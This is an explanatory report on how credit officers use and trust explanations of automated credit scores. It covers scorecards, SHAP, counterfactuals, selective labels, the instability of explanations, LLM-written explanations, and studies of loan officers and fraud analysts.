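# How credit officers read and trust explanations of automated credit decisions, and whether explanations change their overrides

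## What does a credit officer decide when a model has already scored the applicant?

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default, or fail to repay on the agreed terms. Some lenders let the model decide alone. Many others treat its output as a recommendation to approve or reject the application, or to lend a certain amount at a certain rate and term, and leave the final decision to a member of staff. Here, "credit officer" means anyone who makes that decision, whether a loan officer, an underwriter, a credit analyst or a loan evaluator. Officers override the model when their final decision differs from its recommendation. Some systems also show the officer an explanation of why the model gave the applicant that score.

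Whether explanations improve overrides depends on what an officer can add to a score and whether anyone can tell a good override from a bad one. Following a single application makes both points easier to see.

### From application to recorded reason

In an invented example, the owner of a small bakery asks for a loan of $2,000. The lender first collects data. It takes her income, time in business and time at her current address from her application, and gets her past payments, current debts and recent requests for credit from a credit bureau. All of this is hard information, meaning that it fits into standard fields.

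The model turns the applicant's data into a score. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank examiners' manual with text dating from March 2007, describes how developers build a traditional scorecard. They take a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad accounts and about 750 rejected applicants. They look for the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad and assign points to each possible answer. An applicant's score is the sum of her points. The credit card lending handbook of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, says "bad" usually means more than 60 or 90 days late. Some banks now use neural networks and similar methods, which have no table of points to read.

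A score of this kind only ranks applicants. To turn it into a probability of default, the lender compares earlier scores with whether those borrowers later defaulted, a step modellers call calibration. In the FDIC's example, an industry chart predicts that 1 borrower in 20 at a given score will go bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The chart's probability is far too low for that bank, though the score may still rank its borrowers correctly.

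The lender then compares the estimate with a cutoff. If *p* is the probability of default, *g* what the lender earns on a repaid loan and *l* what it loses on a default, the expected profit is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*, which is positive when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the bakery loan would earn $200 or lose $1,800, the break-even probability is 10 percent. If the model estimates the owner's probability of default at 12 percent, the recommendation is to reject. Lenders also weigh growth targets, marketing costs and their appetite for risk. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* separates the prediction step from the decision step because a lender can change the recommendation by moving its cutoff, without changing the estimate.

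According to the OCC, most large retail lenders automatically approve high scores and reject low ones, and send only borderline cases to underwriters. This is called a "gray zone" strategy. Small banks tend to use the score as one input among several. This difference matters when comparing override rates, because officers at gray zone lenders mainly see applicants who scored near the cutoff, like the bakery owner, who was two points from it.

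Other lenders let the officer decide more. At the small-business lender in *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the model recommends whether to approve the loan, as well as its amount, interest rate and term, and the officer then decides all four. The company used officers alone from 2016 to 2020 and the model alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought officers back, partly in response to a government cap on interest and partly to reach clients for whom soft information may matter more. Soft information is what a lender learns from contact with a borrower and finds hard to codify.

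If the system supplies an explanation, it appears at this point. It may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a signed share of the score. For example, the owner's short credit history raised her estimated risk, and her steady income lowered it. Or it may be a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the application, such as a smaller loan, that would have changed the recommendation.

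Suppose the officer has visited the bakery and knows it has just won a contract to supply a school. She approves the loan and records why. *Model Management Best Practices*, by FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, recommends a reason code for every override and warns against vague ones such as "miscellaneous". The OCC notes that banks typically track overrides by reason, sales channel, analyst and score band, because a recurring reason may point to something the model leaves out.

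### Overrides in two directions

The officer at the bakery approved an applicant whom the model would have rejected, which US supervisors call a low-side override. In a high-side override, the applicant passes the cutoff but the officer refuses her. A mistaken low-side override gives a loan to someone who defaults, while a mistaken high-side override turns away someone who would have repaid.

Supervisors have long seen both benefits and risks in overrides. The FDIC accepts that an override adds information the score lacks, but warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says that overrides can widen access to credit, but that using them inconsistently could lead to unlawful discrimination. Longhofer's *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides* sets out the argument that creditworthy minority and lower-income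 households need a human review to get the loans for which they qualify.

For low-side overrides, the OCC suggests comparing their default rate with that of applicants who only just passed. If officers choose well, the best overrides just below the cutoff should perform better than the marginal passes just above it. The OCC adds that in practice, loans below the cutoff often perform worse. Its sample tracking table, where the cutoff seems to be a score of 650, shows the same pattern, with 8 percent of loans going bad in the band just below the cutoff and 5 percent in the band just above. The table also includes 110 applicants above 650 whom officers turned down, but it gives no default rate for them because they received no loans.

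### Trust, reliance and the quality of overrides

Trust is the officer's stated belief that the model is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is her behaviour, meaning whether she follows the recommendation or overrides it. An officer may distrust a model and follow it anyway because her queue is long. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of them with lay participants, and concluded that one cannot tell from trust ratings whether people rely on the right advice.

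Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls "appropriate reliance", means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is overriding a right one. All three depend on which recommendations an officer overrides, which a count of overrides does not show.

In this hypothetical example, a model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. Officer A overrides it 50 times and Officer B 150 times. For comparison, the table also includes an officer who never overrides and one who overrides 50 applications picked at random.

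| | Overrides | Of wrong recommendations | Of right recommendations | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Officer A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Officer B | 150 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

Overriding a wrong recommendation removes an error and overriding a right one adds an error, so overrides reduce the total only if more than half of them correct model errors. The share is 80 percent for A and 40 percent for B. B still does better than chance, since only one in ten random overrides would correct a model error. B also catches more of the model's mistakes than A, 60 against 40, so a study that measured only over-reliance would rank B first. The officer who overrides at random makes as many overrides as A but has the worst result of the four.

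Counting errors equally is a simplification, because on the bakery's figures a wrong approval costs $1,800 and a wrong rejection $200. If A works only on the low side, approving 40 good borrowers and 10 who default, the lender gains $8,000 and loses $18,000. If B works only on the high side, stopping 60 defaulters and turning away 90 people who would have repaid, the lender saves $108,000 and forgoes $18,000. B makes more errors but is more profitable for the lender, though the 90 people wrongly turned away are worse off.

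Plain accuracy can mislead badly when defaults are rare. If 5 applicants in 100 default, a lender that approves everybody is 95 percent accurate but catches no defaulters. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, use a weighted measure, *w* × sensitivity + (1 − *w*) × specificity. Sensitivity is the share of defaulters that the lender catches, specificity is the share of good payers that it accepts, and *w* sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.

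An officer's agreement with the model is as hard to interpret as disagreement, because she might have made the same decision without it. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask participants to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then measure how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often people whose first answer was right keep it despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance). If a lender shows officers the recommendation from the start, its records contain no first judgement to compare. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered bank trial with an intervention period from September 2025 to September 2026, was designed to record the officer's assessment, the AI assessment and the officer's final action.

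### The outcome that nobody sees

The comparison of A and B assumes that we know the right answer for all 1,000 applications, but a lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants. Half of the possible combinations of recommendation and decision end in a refusal, so they produce no repayment outcome.

| Recommendation | Officer's decision | What the lender later learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
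| Reject | Approve (low-side override) | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Approve | Reject (high-side override) | Nothing |
| Reject | Reject | Nothing |

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for the evaluation come from the same decision system one hopes to improve. After a low-side override, the lender can see whether the bakery owner repays or defaults. One default proves little, since a loan with a 5 percent risk will sometimes fail, but the average over many such loans is evidence. A high-side override leaves no loan to observe, so an officer who turns away many sound applicants can look prudent for years because the loans that remain on the books perform well.

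The same gap affects the model. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, points out that lenders train and evaluate scoring models on previously accepted applicants, who do not fully represent the people the model will score. An accuracy of 90 percent measured on accepted applicants may therefore not hold for people the lender used to refuse.

One way to count wrong rejections is to grant some of the loans. Where there are many high-side overrides, FICO suggests approving a small portion of them to see how the accounts perform. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* reports that some high-volume creditors have briefly approved every applicant, giving low credit limits to those they would normally have denied. Few lenders are likely to do this often. The FDIC calls lending to such applicants merely to improve a model cost-prohibitive and potentially harmful.

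The alternative is to estimate the missing outcomes, which the industry calls reject inference. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used credit reports to check whether rejected mortgage applicants were delinquent on any other kind of credit 24 months after applying. Nearly all of them had this information on file, and they defaulted more than accepted applicants. This measure is still a proxy, because someone who keeps up with card payments might have defaulted on a mortgage. Kozodoi found that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a scorecard, and that correcting the evaluation for the missing cases is more promising.

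Studies of overrides have the same problem. The primary outcomes of *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, neither of which measures how many rejections were wrong. Experimenters can instead show officers old applications with known outcomes, but an earlier lender had already accepted every applicant in the set.

### Why lenders keep an officer, and what they hope explanations will do

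One reason to keep a person in the process is soft information. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that a machine learning model is substantially better than loan officers at processing hard information, but officers are better at acquiring soft information. The other reason is accountability. An older guide from the FHA, the US agency that insures mortgages, holds the lender accountable for meeting FHA requirements whatever the automated assessment, and requires a registered underwriter to work through every case the system refers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) makes each bank responsible for managing the risks of its own models, though it is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI. On the same day in April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

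Explanations are meant to help officers accept good advice more readily and detect bad advice. Gadzinski and Castello expect an interpretable model to help overcome people's natural distrust of automated predictions, and *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that earlier research concentrated on maximising how far people follow advice. On disagreeing with advice, Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment with loan evaluators, says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that pushing back against the algorithm led in some cases to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers.

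The hopes can conflict because the officer does not know whether a recommendation is one of the 900 right ones or the 100 wrong ones. Suppose that without explanations she follows 720 of the right recommendations and 50 of the wrong ones, and so makes 230 errors. If persuasive explanations raise those figures to 855 and 80, her errors fall to 125, although she misses 30 more of the model's mistakes. She still does worse than the model alone, which makes 100 errors, so the pair has no collaborative value, the term for an improvement over both the human alone and the model alone. If explanations made her more suspicious instead, she could catch more of the model's errors but add a larger number of her own.

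An explanation fulfills both hopes only if it looks different when the model is wrong, which it sometimes does. If the attribution for the bakery owner rests on an unpaid debt, and the officer has seen the receipt showing the debt was paid, the officer can spot the mistake. But the model never had the school contract as an input, so the explanation assigns it no share of the score, and the list of reasons looks as complete as it would for an applicant with no contract.

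## How is an explanation of a credit score produced, and what does it leave out?

The explanation on a credit officer's screen may be a list of reason codes, a chart of positive and negative numbers, a change that would have reversed the recommendation, a few past borrowers who resemble the applicant, or a paragraph of text. Software produces each kind differently, and the main reason given for the same recommendation can differ from one kind to the next.

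A second invented applicant, a delivery driver, asks for a personal loan from a lender that rejects anyone whose estimated probability of default is 20 percent or higher. The lender's model has three inputs: card utilisation (the share of his credit card limit that he is using), the length of his credit history, and the number of months in the past year in which he had a regular income. The model estimates his probability of default at 23 percent and recommends rejection.

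### Scorecard points and reason codes

A traditional scorecard adds up points, so the reasons for a score are easy to extract. Software compares the applicant's points on each input with a reference figure, finds the inputs where the applicant falls furthest short, and prints a standard phrase for each. These phrases, called reason codes, explain the score, unlike the codes that officers file to justify an override.

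US law accounts for much of the form these explanations take. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites the official comment that these reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) adds that notices rarely list more than four reasons, and that a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. An officer who sees "card utilisation" and "length of credit history" listed for the driver knows where the driver lost points, but not how many.

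Short messages can also seem to contradict each other. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a consumer whose credit report describes low card use as good, "the lower the better", but having fewer than five accounts as risky. Both messages may be accurate, but without the scoring formula the reader can't tell whether opening another card would help.

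### Feature attributions

Tree ensembles and neural networks have no such points, so lenders run a second method to divide the score among the inputs. The most common is SHAP, which applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

SHAP starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, and switches the inputs one at a time to the driver's values, recording how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what has already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives this definition in credit terms. In symbols, the share of input *j* is

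*φ*ⱼ = (1/*M*!) × Σ [*v*(*B* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*B*)]

where *M* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all *M*! orders. *B* is the set of inputs that come before *j* in a given order, and *v*(*B*) is the score when those inputs have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. With 24 inputs there are more than 10²³ orders, so software takes a sample or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

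Suppose high utilisation alone adds 0.4 to the score, a short history alone adds 0.2, and the two together add 1.0. Utilisation adds 0.4 if it changes first and 0.8 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 0.6. The share for history is 0.4. The shares add up to 1.0, but they don't show that much of the risk comes from the combination. Bringing utilisation back to the baseline would remove 0.8, which is more than its share.

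In a linear model the order makes no difference, and the formula reduces to *φ*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ), the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The driver's model is linear in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) prefers this scale because developers typically fit credit models on it.

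| Input | Driver | Average applicant | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 75% | 30% | +0.02 per point | +0.9 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 10 years | −0.05 per year | +0.4 |
| Regular income | 12 months | 10 months | −0.15 per month | −0.3 |

The average applicant has log-odds of −2.2, a 10 percent risk of default. Adding the three shares gives log-odds of −1.2, a risk of 23 percent. The +0.9 share for utilisation multiplies the odds of default by about 2.5.

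LIME, the other common method, makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. Pratama and Tseng (2026) note in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that LIME's explanations can differ from run to run because it alters the copies at random.

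### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual shows the officer which changes to the input values would have been enough for the driver to pass. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, say that an ideal counterfactual changes those values as little as possible.

At the 20 percent cutoff the log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. The driver's are −1.2, so they have to fall by 0.186. Each point of utilisation adds 0.02, so he would have to cut utilisation by 9.3 points, from 75 percent to just under 66. At 65 percent, his risk would be 19.8 percent and the model would recommend approval.

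A credit history of six years instead of two would also bring him to 19.8 percent. Whether ten points of utilisation is a smaller change than four years of history depends on how the software scales the two, and Barocas and colleagues argue that the training data alone are not enough to choose that scale. They also note that inputs seldom change one at a time. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises his income but shortens his time with his employer, so he may follow the advice and still be refused.

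*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) also applies the method to approvals, showing how much worse certain inputs could get before the model would reject the applicant. An officer could read this as a safety margin. For the driver, the equivalent information is that he narrowly missed approval.

### Similar past borrowers

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) of IBM Research presented AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit that includes an early example written for loan officers. They suggested that different people need different explanations. A refused applicant would want to know which factors to change, while an officer checking a recommendation would want to compare the applicant with similar people.

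In one demonstration, a fictional credit officer reviews an applicant called Robert. A method called ProtoDash picks out three past borrowers who, like Robert, had a very recent inquiry on their credit file. All three defaulted, and the officer decides to refuse Robert for now.

The fact that all three borrowers in the display defaulted is no evidence of how often people like Robert default, because the method, according to the demo's description, looks partly for borrowers whose repayment matched the model's prediction for him. Two of the three are also not very similar to Robert. On a scale from 0 to 1, James's similarity to him is 0.690, but Danielle's is 0.114 and Franklin's is 0.108. Franklin's card utilisation was 85 percent, and Robert's is 21 percent. Arya and colleagues used the display to illustrate the software and did not test it on officers.

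Chen and colleagues built a display that gives officers more to check a prediction against by listing the five most similar past cases with the same prediction and whether each borrower fell seriously behind. In their example, the model predicted trouble for all five, but one kept up with the payments. This at least shows an officer that the model is sometimes wrong about similar borrowers.

### What the driver's explanation leaves out

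The driver's three shares add up exactly to his score, which makes the explanation look complete, but they don't show whether the score is right. They divide up the model's output, so they would add up to the same score whether his real risk were 10 percent or 40 percent. An explanation can be perfectly faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed, even when the model's score is wrong.

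The shares also do not identify causes. *CredWise* (2026), which presents a system for assessing credit risk, warns against reading SHAP values as causal effects, and Wachter and colleagues make the same point about counterfactuals. People with high utilisation may default more often because something else, such as losing a job, leads to both high utilisation and default. If the driver borrowed from his sister to bring his card down to 65 percent, he would pass the cutoff with the same total debt and perhaps no better chance of repaying.

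The shares also leave out any fact that the model never had as an input, such as the bakery's school contract. These limits apply even when an officer reads the numbers correctly, and officers sometimes misread them.

### Why the order of reasons can change

Officers and applicants tend to see only the top few reasons, so the order matters. It can change while the score stays the same.

One cause is the baseline used for comparison. Barocas and colleagues reported in 2019 that the official interpretation of Regulation B, the US rule on refusal notices, suggested two comparison groups: all applicants, or those who scored at or slightly above the minimum. Suppose the applicants who only just passed in the driver's case had average utilisation of 65 percent, 8 years of credit history and 10 months of regular income. The table also includes a simpler calculation, weight times value, which in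 effect compares the driver with somebody who has zero on every input.

| Baseline | Log-odds at baseline | Card utilisation | Credit history | Regular income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −2.2 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Applicants who just passed | −1.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Zero on every input | −0.8 | +1.5 | −0.1 | −1.8 | −1.2 |

The main reason for rejection is utilisation in the first row and short credit history in the second. In the third row, his credit history counts in his favour because two years is better than none. The arithmetic is correct in all three rows. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns that an exact total does not show that the reference is appropriate, so the lender has to choose a reference and defend it.

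Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the model had three measures of card debt instead of one: utilisation, total balance, and the number of cards near their limit. Training might put all the weight on utilisation, as before, or spread it so that each measure gets +0.3. The driver's risk is 23 percent either way, but in the second version short credit history, at +0.4, moves to the top of the list.

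*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that changing a model's random seed, learning rate or tree depth can swap the ranks of correlated inputs in an explanation while hardly affecting accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stay stable when developers retrain it, and rank every input. It found this instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that some variables' ranks varied widely in a model of Taiwanese credit card defaults, though the study covers only one dataset and one type of model.

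A lender does not retrain its model between two applicants, so officers are more likely to see this when an updated model gives a familiar kind of applicant a new main reason. In *CredWise*, the overall SHAP rankings were stable, with a correlation of 0.996 between 2017 and 2018. But those rankings average over many loans, so they can stay the same even when the ranking for one applicant changes.

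Grouping related inputs helps but loses detail. If software gives card debt a single share, the driver's +0.9 is not split across several inputs, but the officer can no longer tell whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit.

An explanation also depends on the method used to produce it. On 32,581 consumer loan applications, Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but often ranked them differently. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43, and with so few features, that much agreement could be due to chance. On German Credit, a widely used test dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found only six of ten in common. An officer therefore has more reason to believe that a listed feature matters to the model than to believe its rank.

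### Models that are readable by design

Some researchers would avoid after-the-fact explanation by using a model whose calculation people can follow. In 2018, FICO released about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines and challenged researchers to predict which borrowers would fall 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain the predictions. Most entrants built a black-box model and explained it afterwards. Chen and colleagues instead built a transparent model that sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. It estimates risk from each group, and a weighted sum of the ten estimates gives the final one. They also constrained the model so that a worse value on a known risk factor could never lower the estimated risk.

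Chen and colleagues' readable model was right on 73.8 percent of test cases, compared with 73.2 percent for the best version of XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, and 73.1 percent for the best neural network. They concluded that on this dataset a black box offered no gain in accuracy to justify using it. They ran the comparison themselves, on data in which about half of the borrowers defaulted, far more than most lenders see. On LendingClub loans, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, found that XGBoost was clearly better than ordinary logistic regression at picking out defaulters, with scores of 0.38 and 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did not try a more flexible readable model like Chen's, so we don't know whether one would match XGBoost on that dataset.

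A model can also be too simple. Another team in the challenge, Dash and colleagues, produced a short set of yes/no rules. Chen and colleagues objected that the rules ignored late payments, the age of accounts and how often people opened new ones, and that applicants might worry if most of their credit history did not count. They also said that loan officers typically want a probability of default. The rules were right on 71.1 percent of cases, not far behind, but were much worse at ranking applicants by risk, scoring 0.62 against 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Part of that gap is unavoidable because a yes/no rule cannot rank the people within each group.

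With a readable model, the officer can check the whole calculation, so she can be sure the explanation is faithful to the model. Someone still has to decide which parts of the calculation to show her. For one applicant with a 95.2 percent risk, Chen and colleagues' software lists four main factors, but two of them are about the average age of the applicant's accounts, which is less than 48 months and therefore also less than 69 months. A readable model also leaves out any fact that was never an input.

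### Text written by a language model

The newest kind of explanation is a paragraph written by a language model, which may be easier to read than a column of log-odds. Its faithfulness to the credit model depends heavily on whether the language model is given the attributions or has to guess them.

Geng and colleagues tested both in February 2026. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 input features, then drew 500 test loans, split evenly among correct and incorrect predictions of default and repayment. The three language models were GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models.

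In the first task, each language model had to copy a finished ranking of the features. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, a feature name with "months" in place of "years". This shows that the models can follow a strict format, but the task did not require them to write sentences or state the direction of any feature's effect.

In the second task, the language model was given only the borrower's data and the predicted probability, and was asked to name the four features that mattered most. The table gives the average share of those four that matched the reference, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

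| | Logistic, no examples | Logistic, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Four features drawn at random from 24 would match 16.7 percent of the time, so several of these results are worse than chance. When the models were asked to rank all 24 features, Gemini never returned a complete list, and the other two produced rankings that agreed only weakly with the reference (Kendall's τ of 0.40 at best).

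The choice of reference may explain some of the disagreement. For the logistic model, Geng and colleagues multiplied each weight by its input value. Unless the inputs are first centred on their averages, this calculation can count a short history in the applicant's favour, as it did for the driver. But agreement was also low for XGBoost, where the reference was SHAP. Even a stronger language model could not tell from the prompt which credit model produced a probability, because many different models could produce the same one from the same data. For the same reason, when a language model does the scoring itself, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats the model's account of its own reasons as an unverified claim.

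Lenders are more likely to want something between the two tasks, where the language model turns attributions it is given into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared this kind of prose with the SHAP values behind it. On German Credit, one large Mistral model stated the applicant's values correctly 90.0 percent of the time, the direction of each factor's effect 81.0 percent of the time, and the order of the factors 72.3 percent of the time. Pratama and Tseng gave a much smaller model the top four factors with their signs, and in a case they audited, the text reversed the signs of three.

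The errors follow a pattern. In the German data, having no checking account, having no known savings and having a credit history labelled "critical" all sound unfavourable but lowered the estimated risk. Those three values accounted for 43 percent of the wrong directions on that dataset. An officer would probably also expect them to count against the applicant, and so would have little reason to question the text. Pratama and Tseng conclude that careful prompting is not enough and that lenders need to check the finished text against the attributions.

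## How do credit officers read the reasons a model gives?

Little published research has observed credit officers reading a model's reasons. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), which draws on interviews with banks and supervisors, one bank described a mortgage model that supports middle-office staff with traffic-light colours. That description doesn't show how the staff interpret the tool. Researchers have done more detailed work with fraud analysts, employment counsellors and real estate experts, who also combine a model's output with their own judgement. The best evidence on credit officers themselves comes from a lender that had no scoring model.

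### What officers notice without a model

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Miao Liu studied more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese small-business lender between 2011 and 2015. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random, so each officer had a similar mix of borrowers. Officers saw 70 items of hard information, or 205 variables counting each category separately. They could also look at photographs of the business and phone the borrower, relatives or co-workers before deciding whether to lend and how much.

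Liu trained one machine learning model to predict repayment and a separate model to imitate each of 28 officers. The repayment model used 147 variables, while the officer models used only 25 to 56. A weighted sum of those variables accounted for 83 to 92 percent of the variation in each officer model's decisions. The officers seem to have relied on a short list of factors and mostly considered them separately.

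Combinations mattered for profit. Liu estimated that giving the larger loans to the borrowers the repayment model ranked highest would have raised the profit rate from the officers' 15.6 percent to 21.5 percent. A model limited to weighted sums would have earned 13.5 percent, less than the officers did.

Officers also overreacted to salient figures. Liu classed an applicant's information as salient if at least one accounting figure, such as the change in cash flow, was among the worst 5 percent. This was true of 28.1 percent of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8 percent of those who didn't, so salient information did indicate a higher risk of default. But officers were 28 percent more likely to rank these applicants differently from the repayment model, and tended to rank them too low. More experienced officers did no better and may have done worse.

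The same figures also led officers to find out more about applicants. Liu calls them "red flags" that show officers where to look for soft information. Officers spent 13 percent more time on applicants with salient figures. Liu measured soft information as the part of a decision that the hard information could not explain. For these applicants, that part varied 40 percent more and was a better predictor of repayment.

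A simple model in the 2020 version of the study explains why an extreme figure is worth a phone call. Suppose borrower quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the officer sees a figure *x*, which is quality plus noise. She doesn't know the variance of the noise, σ², but can learn it by making a call that costs *C*. The call is worth making when

*x*² > *C* / Var[1/(1 + σ²)]

If σ² is equally likely to be 1 or 3, then 1/(1 + σ²) is either 1/2 or 1/4, and its variance is 1/64. A call that costs 1/16 is worthwhile only when *x* is above 2 or below −2, because learning that an ordinary figure is unreliable would barely change the officer's view of the borrower. The formula gives the same result for good and bad surprises, but Liu found that officers responded to them differently, and that unusually good figures did not prompt them to search further for soft information.

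A ranked list of reasons is short and reads like a sum, so it suits the way these officers already worked. If they responded to a listed reason as they did to an extreme figure, they would give the top reason too much weight but would also be more likely to ask about it. An officer might phone the delivery driver about his card utilisation and learn that he had just paid for a van repair. She would probably not phone about his regular income, which counted in his favour. The list would help her little with combinations of inputs, because a feature attribution divides their joint effect among the separate inputs. These are predictions, since Liu's officers never saw such a list.

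### Checking the reasons against experience

In card fraud detection, as at lenders that send only borderline applications to credit officers, software decides the clear cases and people review the rest. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, using past transactions from a large online merchant. The merchant's model gives each transaction a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most transactions below 500 and declines those above 617. The analysts review those in between and can approve them, decline them or escalate them to a senior colleague.

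The experiment had seven versions, each with 500 transactions. In one, the analysts saw only the transaction data, and in another they also saw the score. Three versions added the six most important features according to SHAP, LIME or a third attribution method, TreeInterpreter. The last two were placebos. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

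Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They assumed that a legitimate sale is worth four times its price, including future purchases, that a missed fraud costs three times the price, and that a wrongly declined sale costs 0.8 times the price. About 15 percent of the transactions were fraudulent. If all the transactions were the same size, approving every one would lose about 13 percent of possible revenue.

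| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

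The score alone made the analysts faster and more accurate. It did not significantly reduce lost revenue, because the gain in accuracy came mostly from declining fewer legitimate sales, the cheaper kind of mistake here. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve revenue or accuracy, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The real explanations did no better than the placebos.

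Analysts caught fewer frauds when they had explanations, but each version contained only about 75 frauds, so the gap of roughly ten percentage points amounts to seven or eight transactions. The gap was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a harmful effect of that size. The order of the versions also complicates the comparison, because the analysts worked through the explanations one after another, with the placebos last, and may have become better at ignoring them.

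Their confidence rose even though their results did not improve. They said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. They also noticed when an explanation made no sense. They rated the available information lower with the placebos than with no explanation, although the same data and score were on the screen. Their decisions were about as good with the placebos as with no explanation.

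An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues with the same analysts was more favourable to explanations. As Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it, analysts became less accurate when they saw the score and recovered much of the loss when they also saw explanations. But half of the transactions were fraudulent, the analysts could not escalate a case, and the accuracy measure did not account for the cost of different mistakes.

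In interviews after the later experiment, one analyst said the reasons pointed to parts of the data worth a closer look, but that how carefully to consider the reasons depended on whether they kept making sense in light of past experience. Another stopped using explanations that did not make sense, which made their work much faster. The third read the explanations carefully, double-checked them, and expected to speed up as trust grew. The analysts commonly wanted reasons they could easily check against the rest of the data or their team's usual practice, and wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier transactions.

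The experiment itself may have caused some of this checking. The analysts had fewer transactions to review than usual, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that at least some of them verified the listed values more thoroughly than they would at work. They also didn't get the feedback on their decisions that they normally would.

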